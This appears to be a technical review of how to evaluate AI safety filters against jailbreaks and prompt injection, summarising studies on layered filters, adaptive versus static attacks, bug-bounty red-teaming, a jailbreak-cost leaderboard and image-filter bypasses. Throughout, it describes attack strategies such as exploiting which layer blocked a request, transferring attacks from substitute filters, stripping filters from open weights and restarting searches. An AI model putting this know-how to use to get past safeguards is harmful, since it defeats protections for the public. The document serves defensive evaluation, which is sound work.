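McKenzie and colleagues measured how much it matters whether an attacker knows which layer blocked a request. They protected an open language model, Qwen3-14B, with a prompt filter and an output filter, and tested it on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. An established attack that rewords each request 40 times, without reacting to the filters, got no harmful answers. A search that used information about which layer had blocked each attempt got past the layers one at a time and succeeded on 71% of the requests.

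The 71% is the success rate of the best of four finished attacks, counting a request as broken if any of 40 rewordings worked. It therefore applies to a persistent attacker with a good method, who would also have needed about 500 hours on high-end graphics processors to prepare the attack. The filters were the same in both tests, though. The 0% was accurate for an attack that ignored them, but anyone who read it as a measure of the filters' strength would have greatly overestimated them.

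McKenzie and colleagues report that the interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that a user could infer it for OpenAI's GPT-5 from side effects over several queries. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every request through every stage, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage blocked it. Running every stage would probably cost more for images, because the operator would have to generate a picture for every prompt it had already decided to refuse.

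Hiding the layer makes a search harder without making either filter better at recognising harm. A claim that depends on this secrecy fails if the information leaks. A developer can avoid relying on secrecy by giving testers the information and reporting how the filters performed against them.

An attacker who makes **no queries** to the target can also prepare on a substitute. McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks against a different set of filters that they fully controlled, then used them on the target, and 33% of the ClearHarm requests succeeded. The experiment did involve some queries, because to save time they picked the most promising attacks by checking them against the target's individual layers. They also note that this attack wouldn't work on a filter that reads the answer as the model writes it. Still, it did far better than the rewording attack, which also used no feedback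 from the target, because it was designed with filters in mind. A low success rate for a list of older jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a product can withstand even attackers who never probe it.

### Query limits and account bans

A tester's access includes the number of queries they can make, and automated searches can need a great many. McKenzie and colleagues ran their search against the prompt filter 20 times. Each run went through 1,024 rounds and tested its candidates on 16 harmful requests in each round, which takes at least 16,000 queries.

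Suppose a provider banned accounts after 20 blocked requests and its filter blocked 80% of attempts. An account would last about 25 attempts, so a single run would use up about 640 accounts. If a new account takes an hour to set up, the ban protects the product better than the filter does. For each request, the attack prepared on a substitute needs to try only its 40 rewordings on the real product, which would use up one or two accounts. Bans are therefore more effective against attackers who learn by probing the product than against those who prepare elsewhere.

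Testers often work without these limits. The search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's prompt filter using accounts exempt from bans, learning only whether each query was flagged. This shows a weakness in the classifiers themselves. Whether the same search would succeed from ordinary accounts depends on how quickly the provider notices the large number of blocked requests. The paper recommends monitoring queries in batches as well as individually.

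When testers fail to break a filter, the result is stronger evidence of the filter's robustness if they did not face bans. Cunningham and colleagues gave their human testers free queries, sample questions with the grading criteria, and rewards of up to $35,000. These testers found no universal jailbreak, which is stronger evidence than the same result from testers who had to pay for each query.

If developers want to count bans in the safety claim, they have to measure their effect, for example by adding the time needed to open new accounts, as Clymer and colleagues propose. They also have to describe the rule they actually enforce. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions suspensions "in some cases" of continuing biological misuse. This is much looser than a ban after 20 blocked requests, so a tester who assumed the stricter rule would overstate the protection.

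### Filters shipped with open weights

When a developer releases a generator for anyone to download, a filter in the package runs on the user's own computer. The user can remove it. In the notation for image systems, this sets F₁ and F₂ to 0 for every input, and the chance of success becomes

P(x is forbidden),

which depends only on the generator. The filter's measured bypass rate has dropped out of the formula, so a filter that blocked 99.9% of attacks in testing gives no more assurance against this user than one that blocked none.

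Removing the filter takes little skill. *CuRSE-Bench* disabled Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which normally runs during generation, and applied it separately to the finished pictures to count those it would have blocked.

A test of such a filter can still support a claim about another company's service. If that company hosts the model and runs the filter on its own servers, customers can't switch the filter off, so the pass rate is relevant. The claim has to name the service, because nothing guarantees that the filter stays on in a downloaded copy of the model.

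When a company protects a closed product with a filter whose weights are public, customers can't remove the filter, but an attacker can download a copy and study it offline with full access to gradients, without sending the company any suspicious queries. Black-box testing would give the tester less access to the filter than the attacker has, so the test has to use the weights. Because attackers can study a public filter this way, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their filters or closely related models.

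Developers of open models can also try to build protection into the generator. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this by removing dangerous material from the training data, so the finished model contains less of it. Combining this with a training method that disrupts harmful internal activity made the models more resistant to attacks that supply examples in the prompt or tamper with that activity. Neither measure is a separate safety filter that a user could delete. Evidence that they work has to come from tests in which the attacker can alter the model.

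### Whether the layers multiply

Two filters that each let through 10% of attacks will together let through 1% only if they make their mistakes independently.

*CuRSE-Bench* reports how many prompts passed each layer and how many passed both, for five image generators. The figures below are for its control prompts, which are recognisably harmful without special cultural knowledge. The expected column is the product of the two layers' separate pass rates.

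| Generator | Passed text filter | Passed image filter | Expected to pass both | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 92.1% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.1% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 92.1% | 91.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 92.1% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

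In four of the five rows, more prompts passed than independence predicts, but the differences are small. If the sample was 140 prompts, which fits all the percentages, the gap for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is fewer than two prompts.

The text filter is the same in every row and would have blocked the same 11 prompts each time, which account for 55 pictures across the five generators. In the combined reconstructed counts, the image filters blocked 11 of those 55 pictures (20%) but only 28 of the other 645 (about 4%). The layers seem to overlap on the most obvious cases, so the image filter adds less than its own block rate implies. The evidence is only suggestive, because the five rows reuse the same prompts.

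OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 supports the same conclusion with more data. One layer missed 156 of the 685 violations and the other missed 87. If their misses were independent, about 20 violations would have got past both layers, but 27 did.

*CuRSE-Bench* shows that two filters can pass a test of independence and still give little protection. Its culture-specific prompts describe scenes that look ordinary but carry a harmful meaning in one region. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 98.9% of these prompts passed each filter and 97.8% passed both, as independence predicts. The filters rarely blocked the same prompt because neither could recognise the local symbols, so each blocked very few prompts at all.

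When layers share weaknesses like this, multiplying their miss rates can understate how many attacks get past all of them. Suppose a filter has two layers, and half of all attacks are easy to recognise while the other half are hard. Each layer misses 1% of the easy attacks and 50% of the hard ones, and within each half the layers miss attacks independently. Each layer then misses 25.5% of attacks overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 6.5%. But 12.5% of attacks get past both layers, nearly twice as many, because most of the attacks that one layer misses are hard ones, and the other layer misses half of those.

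An adaptive attacker makes this worse. Whether the layers fail independently depends on the mix of attacks, and the attacker chooses the mix. Someone who notices that the easy kind never works will send only the hard kind, and 25% of those will get past both layers. An attacker can also search for inputs that both layers miss, or find a way past each layer in turn and combine the solutions, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The original rates don't limit how high the combined bypass rate can then go, so it could reach 100%.

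Developers can reduce the overlap by using layers that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared layers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming and found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But the exchanges were a fixed set, and nobody had written them to fool that combination.

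Dependence can also help the defender, because a disguise that gets past the filters can spoil the output, as with the reworded image prompts in *Mind the Gap*. In text, when Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack also did worse than simple rewording when they removed the filters. An estimate built from separate layer rates misses this loss of quality as well as the shared blind spots. To measure both, a tester has to attack the complete system and count the harmful outputs that reach the user.

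## Running the search against text filters

A tester who attacks a complete text system must first choose between a static test and an adaptive search. A static test runs a fixed list of prompts that the tester wrote or collected before seeing the filter. An adaptive search changes each attempt based on the filter's response to the last one. On some systems, switching from a static test to an adaptive search alone raises the measured attack success rate from near zero to above 90%.

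### Static tests and adaptive searches

Static tests are inexpensive and repeatable. Every product gets the same prompts, so a customer can compare two filters, and a developer can check whether an update made a filter worse. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a test that measures how often a system stays within policy on a set of prompts, first without and then with publicly known jailbreaks. If a system stayed within policy 95% of the time without the jailbreaks and 80% with them, its "Resilience Gap" would be 15 percentage points. MLCommons wants such results to serve as auditable records for governance frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

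A public list of test prompts becomes less useful once developers know what is on it, because they can block those prompts without making the filter better at recognising new ones. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. A perfect score on a static test can therefore mean either that the filter is strong or that the list is out of date.

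A determined attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else. A static test leaves this out, so a claim about determined attackers needs an adaptive search, even though such a search costs more, is harder to repeat, and never puts two products through exactly the same attempts. A static test can still support a claim about casual users who copy jailbreaks from the internet.

### Choosing a search method

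Testers can choose between several families of search, which need different access and have different weaknesses.

| Family | What it needs | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The weights of the target or a close copy | Uses the most information about the target | Slow and unreliable on text |
| Query-based | Scores, or at least allow-or-block answers | Works on closed products | Can need a great many queries |
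| Led by a language model | The system's ordinary answers | Writes fluent attempts and can use feedback in words | Tends to reuse known tricks |
| Transferred from another model | A substitute to practise on | Imitates an attacker who gives no warning | May fail only because the substitute was a poor match |
| Human | Ordinary access | Can invent new approaches | Expensive, and skill varies widely |

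Gradient-based search works less well on text than its level of access would suggest. A gradient shows how to adjust the numbers that represent a word, but the adjusted numbers rarely match a real word. The search has to move to a nearby word, which may have a different effect. GCG, the best-known method, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that edit the text directly. A gradient-based search can fail for reasons unrelated to the filter, so a tester who used only this method would have a weak result despite having the best access.

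The families can also overlap. In one search that Nasr and colleagues ran, a program kept a pool of promising attempts, as a query-based search does, while a language model wrote new ones.

### Setting a budget and deciding when to stop

The search budget should use the same units as the claim being tested. If the claim is that breaking the filter takes more than a stated amount of money or skilled work, the budget should be set in money or hours. If the claim is about how often attacks succeed, each harmful request should get the same fixed number of tries, because extra tries on easy requests would distort the success rate.

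Testers should also record how many queries each success took. Anyone can then work out what the success rate would have been on a smaller budget, and see whether a filter slowed the search even when it didn't stop it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries for its first success with no filter, 22 with Google's Model Armor filter and 46 with an open filter called PIGuard. These medians leave out the hardest cases, in which the search failed. Even so, the difference between 13 and 46 queries matters little to an attacker who automates the search.

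A stopping rule is easier to defend if the tester sets it in advance. Stopping at the first failure is enough to show that a weakness exists, but not to estimate how often the filter fails. A search that stops because the launch date has arrived may still have been improving. A better rule is to stop when several fresh starts, using more than one type of search, have found nothing new over a stated amount of further effort.

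### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) directly compares weak and strong tests on the same defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences, using methods they thought likely to work against each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

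Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to make the system act against its user's wishes. For most of these ten, an attack succeeded if it made an AI assistant take an action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email to a stranger.

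| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
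| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The Data Sentinel figure, for example, is how accurately the system performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The MetaSecAlign rate contrasts with its developers' earlier report that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of AI assistants that use tools, succeeded 2% of the time.

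Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- A gradient-based search, GCG, which they ran only against RPO and which succeeded 96% of the time.
- A language model that learned from its own results. It proposed an attempt, saw the system's response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions for each test case and trained the model to favour whatever scored well. They also gave it the part of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.
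- An evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote the best attempts so far and another rated the results from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- An online competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

MELON is a defence that runs the assistant a second time with a substitute task and checks whether it takes the same actions. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it works, and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied the paper and the code.

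The results for the four separate filters show most clearly what a static test can miss. Below, "fixed" means AgentDojo's standard attack and "adaptive" means the evolutionary search.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
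| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |

The fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter. A developer who put any of these filters in front of that model and ran the fixed attack would have measured a perfect score, and the filter would have contributed nothing to it. PromptGuard would have looked flawless, although the adaptive search did just as well with it as without it. (The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks, so its 81% doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.)

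Some filters did help against the adaptive search. PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 100% to 71% on one model and from 75% to 49% on the other, but it also caused a lot of over-refusal. The assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their results are strong evidence against the original claims of near-zero attack success, but much weaker evidence about whether a filter would make an attack require more resources than a particular kind of attacker has.

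### What human testers added

The evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that human participants also attacked. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, and people needed fewer tries than the search.

This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario while the search ran only once, without restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A typical person was therefore not better than the search, but a large group was, probably because its members tried different things.

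The share of human attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a filter. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. The filter probably did not make the assistant easier to attack. Participants differed in skill and chose how much effort to spend on each task, and a few people who resubmit a working attack can raise the rate considerably. Whether anyone succeeded, and how much work it took, is more informative.

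### Whether those defences resemble production filters

Only four of the 12 defences are separate filters. One is Model Armor, a commercial Google product, and the other three are small classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. The version of PromptGuard in the human competition, for example, has 86 million parameters. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use much larger language models trained to act as filters.

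The task was also different. A content filter looks for harmful material, such as instructions for making a weapon, while a prompt-injection filter has to detect instructions the user never gave, even when they appear as harmless-looking sentences in an email. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing that would look harmful out of context, so a filter could not have blocked them without also blocking many legitimate messages. A request for weapon instructions is harder to disguise without changing its meaning.

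The attacker in these tests also saw each filter's confidence score, which a production system can hide. For these reasons, the 90% figures aren't reliable estimates for a large company's content filter. The finding about static tests applies better to such filters, because McKenzie and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on filters for harmful content.

### Human red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

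Anthropic's filters have faced much longer attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) reported a human test of an early prototype of the two-filter version.

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Each tester received a description of how the system worked and the same ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were trying to find a universal jailbreak, one method that would get all ten answered. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report and about $95,000 in total.

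To grade the testers' answers, the researchers first collected answers to each question from a model without safety training and turned them into a checklist of key information. A language model then scored the testers' answers against the checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safety training. For most of the programme, testers could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more. A real attacker would rarely get such reliable feedback.

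Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They based this estimate on usage logs, adjusted to match the hours testers reported in a survey. They warn that testers may have overstated their hours, and their headline claim is a more cautious "over 3,000 hours".

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different choice of ten questions could have produced a noticeably better or worse result. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with answers that matched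 the checklist because they were very long.

The researchers then replayed a random sample of the testers' attempts on versions of the system with fewer safeguards.

| Version of the system | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no filters | 16% |
| Safety training only | 14% |
| Safety training and prompt filter | 2% |
| Safety training, prompt filter and output filter | 0.5% |

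The 99.5% pass rate overstates the filters' effect, because 84% of the attempts failed even when nothing was protecting the model. Sharma and colleagues think testers had changed the questions so much to get them past the filters that the answers were no longer useful. It is fairer to compare the attempts' success rates without and with the filters, 14% and 0.5%. By that measure, the filters still stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

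This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Anthropic's chat product, which made it too strict to deploy commercially. The researchers later built a usable version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the filter's training, after removing attempts that failed on an unrestricted model. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. The test was well designed but used a fixed list of attacks, and the human testers, who had spent thousands of hours on the prototype, had not attacked this version.

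### What the 2026 version found

Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar reward programme on four later systems, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
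|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output filters (the older design) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Two-stage version with a probe (the production system) | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The older design uses the same basic arrangement that withstood the 2025 test. Here its thresholds were much looser, with only 0.073% of production traffic refused, and testers found four universal jailbreaks at an average of 27 hours each. The questions and the protected model had also changed, so the stricter thresholds may not be the only reason for the better result in 2025. But the statement that "Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming" would have misled anyone who relied on this version.

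The production system did best, with one high-risk vulnerability found in about 1,736 hours of testing. But testers sent it far fewer queries than the older design, so the evidence that it is better is weaker than it appears from the raw counts. At the older design's rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the production system would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, testers would still find one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

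For the two-stage system without a probe, nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak that matched an unrestricted model's level of detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who had seen only the programme's 569,000 queries could have concluded that no such attack was feasible.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

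Most red-team results cover a single company's product under conditions the company chose. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on competing products and announced the results in July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Timm and colleagues describe the method in the technical report.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer, using 360 harmful requests across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

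Running every combination on every request would have taken too many runs, so the researchers eliminated weak attacks in three rounds. An attack had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Those that passed all three rounds counted as universal jailbreaks. The first round alone required 240,000 runs for four models, and the whole search took several hundred thousand prompts. The early rounds probably eliminated few good attacks, since an attack that worked on 75% of requests would have about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

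| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24.

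The expert's combinations were universal far more often than the random ones, at 77% versus 6.3% on Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both sets used the same building blocks, so the difference came from the expert's knowledge of which ones work well together. The random and expert attacks also tended to succeed on the same models and domains, which suggests that the expert exploited known kinds of weakness more efficiently and didn't find new ones.

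This is a static test, even though a program generated the attacks. The team fixed all 1,500 combinations in advance, and the system's answers only determined which ones went on to the next round. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that revise an attack by querying the target. They say these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended systems, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The result is therefore least informative for the two models that did best.

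The $14,000 figure needs care for the same reason. It is a statistical estimate of the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit, if one exists. When 1,000 random draws all fail, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million. An attacker who used a different method might pay more or less than $14,000, and one who had to build the toolkit first would pay more than any of these estimates.

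The low figures are much firmer evidence. A universal jailbreak that costs $58 to find refutes a claim that the product is hard to break, whatever other methods might achieve. FAR.AI therefore presents its standard as a minimum. Failing it shows that a product lacks the best available protection, but passing it doesn't certify the product as secure. The scores also cover the whole product, including trained refusals, and not just the filters.

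### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures robustness by how long it takes an expert to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours of expert effort, about 40 times as much, and required a new jailbreak.

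That is a large improvement, but a pass-or-fail result would not have shown it, because the institute broke both systems. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

The improvement was also uneven. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that biological misuse took five hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put the most effort into preventing biological misuse, and some of their filters cover nothing else. The institute also found malicious requests that some systems answered without any jailbreak. A time-to-break figure for biological weapons therefore doesn't apply to fraud or harassment, even in the same product.

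More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the systems in a public competition. It attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their safeguards, so a customer can't assume that a newer or more capable model has a better filter.

These times are for human experts. In February 2026, the institute's researchers also succeeded against strongly defended systems with an automated search, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*.

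### How a weak search shows itself

A tester can check a search by running it on a version of the system that ought to fail, such as one with the filter switched off or its threshold loosened. If the search finds no successful attacks there either, its failure against the real filter is no evidence that the filter works. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini fails this check. So does one task in the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, in which 0.0% of submissions to GPT-5 succeeded with or without the Protect AI filter.

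The check works best when the weakened system differs from the real one only in its filter. FAR.AI's attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro many times, which shows that the attacks worked on those models, but not that they suited Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards may have different weak points. To test that, their developers would have to run the same attacks on these two models with some of the safeguards removed.

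Another warning sign is that the success rate is still rising when the query budget runs out. Suppose a search gets 4% of requests past the filter after 100 queries each, 8% after 200 and 12% after 400. Each doubling has added four points, and there is no reason to expect the gains to stop there. A report that gave only the 12% would hide the fact that the rate was still rising.

Progress can also come suddenly. When Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack Data Sentinel, its early attempts all scored poorly. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A tester who had stopped before then would have seen only low scores and might have concluded that the defence was solid.

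A plateau at the end of a long search can mislead in the same way. The evolutionary search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet people later succeeded in every scenario where it had failed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that running several searches in parallel would have helped more than running one search for longer, because results varied widely between runs. A tester who sees a plateau should therefore restart the search from different starting points before treating the plateau as the filter's limit.

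Fresh starts help less if every attempt comes from the same family of attack. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations adapts to the target, however varied they look. Participants in the reward programme for Anthropic's two-stage filter made hundreds of thousands of queries but missed what experts with automated tools found. If a second family of attack quickly succeeds where the first found nothing, the first result mainly reflected the limits of the method, and the tester has good reason to try a third.

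## Running the search against image filters, and how the results compare

The kinds of search that testers use on text generators also work on image generators, and the same advice about budgets and fresh starts applies. But a prompt that gets past an image system's filter often produces a harmless picture. Some studies report the bypass rate as a main result, and that rate can be more than ten times the rate at which forbidden pictures reach the user.

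### Three conditions for an image failure

An attempt on an image system succeeds only if three things happen:

1. The prompt gets past the prompt filter.
2. The generator draws the forbidden thing.
3. The picture gets past the output filter.

The attack success rate is the product of three rates, each measured on the attempts that survived the previous step:

attack success rate = P(prompt passes) × P(picture is forbidden, if the prompt passed) × P(picture passes, if it is forbidden)

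In the earlier invented example of 100 attempts, the three rates were 60%, 33% and 25%, which multiply to 5%. The first rate depends only on the prompt and the filter, while the other two also vary from run to run.

The filter and the generator often use different models to process the prompt. Each model splits the words into units and converts them into numbers in its own way, so a change that hides the meaning from one may leave it clear to the other. *Mind the Gap* calls this mismatch the "filter-generator discrepancy". An attacker has to disguise the prompt enough to pass the filter, but too much disguise keeps the generator from producing the intended image. When the researchers gave their search a stricter target for evading the filter, its prompts passed but no longer produced the intended content. Text attackers face a similar trade-off because disguising a prompt can make a language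 model's answers less accurate.

Each query also takes more computation, because the system has to generate a whole picture for every prompt that passes. Another model then has to examine the picture before the search can distinguish a near miss from a harmless image. If the system returns only a refusal, there is no picture to guide the search.

### High bypass rates with few unsafe images

*Mind the Gap* measured the first two conditions separately. The researchers started with 150 unsafe prompts, of which 120 were sexual and the rest covered violence, politics, racial discrimination and misleading descriptions. They combined two prompt filters with three versions of Stable Diffusion to make six systems, none with an output filter, and ran six attack methods on each. They used two automatic detectors, MHSC and Q16, to judge the pictures.

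The table shows the results for one of these systems, in which a small text classifier called DistilBert-NSFW protects Stable Diffusion 1.5. MHSC classified the pictures, and the counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | What it used to prepare the prompts | Prompts that passed | Unsafe first picture | Unsafe share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | No access to the target | 51 (34.0%) | 3 (2.0%) | 6% |
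| PGJ | No access to the target | 91 (60.7%) | 33 (22.0%) | 36% |
| SneakyPrompt | Up to 60 queries per prompt to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different filter | 50 (33.3%) | 20 (13.3%) | 40% |
| FGD-Jail (the study's own method) | Public substitutes for the filter and the generator | 113 (75.3%) | 64 (42.7%) | 57% |
| U3-Attack | No access to the target | 22 (14.7%) | 16 (10.7%) | 73% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Gradients from the part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that reads the prompt | 4 (2.7%) | 4 (2.7%) | 100% |

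DACA and SneakyPrompt got almost the same number of prompts past the filter, but SneakyPrompt produced nearly seven times as many unsafe pictures. MMA-Diffusion got only four prompts through but produced more unsafe pictures than DACA, which got 51 through. Ranking these methods by bypass rate would put DACA third and MMA-Diffusion last.

The bypass rate also can't show how the risk changes when an operator replaces the generator. The same FGD-Jail prompts passed the same filter 75.3% of the time in all three systems, because the filter doesn't check the image. The images produced from those prompts still depended on the generator.

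| Generator | Unsafe first picture (MHSC) | At least one unsafe in four (MHSC) | Unsafe first picture (Q16) | At least one unsafe in four (Q16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 53.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 25.3% | 35.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| SDXL | 18.7% | 18.7% | 30.0% | 32.7% |

First-try success, as measured by MHSC, fell by more than half when the generator changed from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL and the filter stayed the same. An operator who credited the filter with that improvement would be wrong, and could lose the improvement by changing generators again. The choice of detector can also change which generator ranks second, since MHSC classified fewer pictures from SDXL as unsafe than from Stable Diffusion 3.5, while Q16 classified more.

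MMA-Diffusion's results depended even more on the generator. The second filter, a language model called ShieldGemma, let through 48 of the method's prompts. Of these, 45 produced an unsafe first picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose internals the method had used, compared with 19 on SDXL and 11 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

**Several pictures per prompt.** Generating four pictures per prompt instead of one raised FGD-Jail's overall success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 25.3% to 35.3%. About 34% of the prompts that passed gave an unsafe first picture, and if each of them had had that same chance on every run, the overall rate would have reached about 61%. Some prompts probably work on most runs and others on almost none, so an attacker gains more from trying a new prompt than from re-running a failed one. Testers should therefore report the number of prompts and the number of pictures per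 prompt.

The four-picture figures seem to come from a separate batch of images. For U3-Attack on SDXL, Q16 flagged the first picture as unsafe for 13.3% of prompts, but flagged at least one of four pictures for only 12.0%. That couldn't happen if the four included the first. The gap is two of the 150 prompts.

FGD-Jail prepared its prompts on substitute filters without querying the target, so its results depended on how closely the substitutes resembled the target. When the researchers used only a small text classifier as the substitute, the bypass rate was 80.0% against DistilBert-NSFW, which is the same type of filter, and 10.7% against ShieldGemma. When they used only a language-model filter, the rates were 66.0% against DistilBert-NSFW and 43.3% against ShieldGemma. A developer who tested ShieldGemma with the classifier version would have measured a block rate of about 90%, mostly because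 the prompts had been prepared on the wrong type of filter.

The researchers also sent prompts to OpenAI's GPT-image-2, a commercial product whose safeguards they couldn't see. They counted a "bypass" whenever the product returned a picture, whether or not it was unsafe. The bypass rate was 93.3% for DACA's prompts and 100% for MMA-Diffusion's, but MHSC rated none of the first pictures unsafe. FGD-Jail had the same bypass rate as DACA, but 22.2% of its prompts gave an unsafe first picture. Over four pictures, its success rate was 26.7% according to MHSC and 40.0% according to Q16. These percentages would all fit a sample of 45 prompts, in which case the 22.2% is ten prompts.

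### JailbreakDiffBench

A system that filters both prompts and generated images shows the same gap. In the 2025 benchmark *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues tested prompt filters and image filters separately, then attacked a combination of the two.

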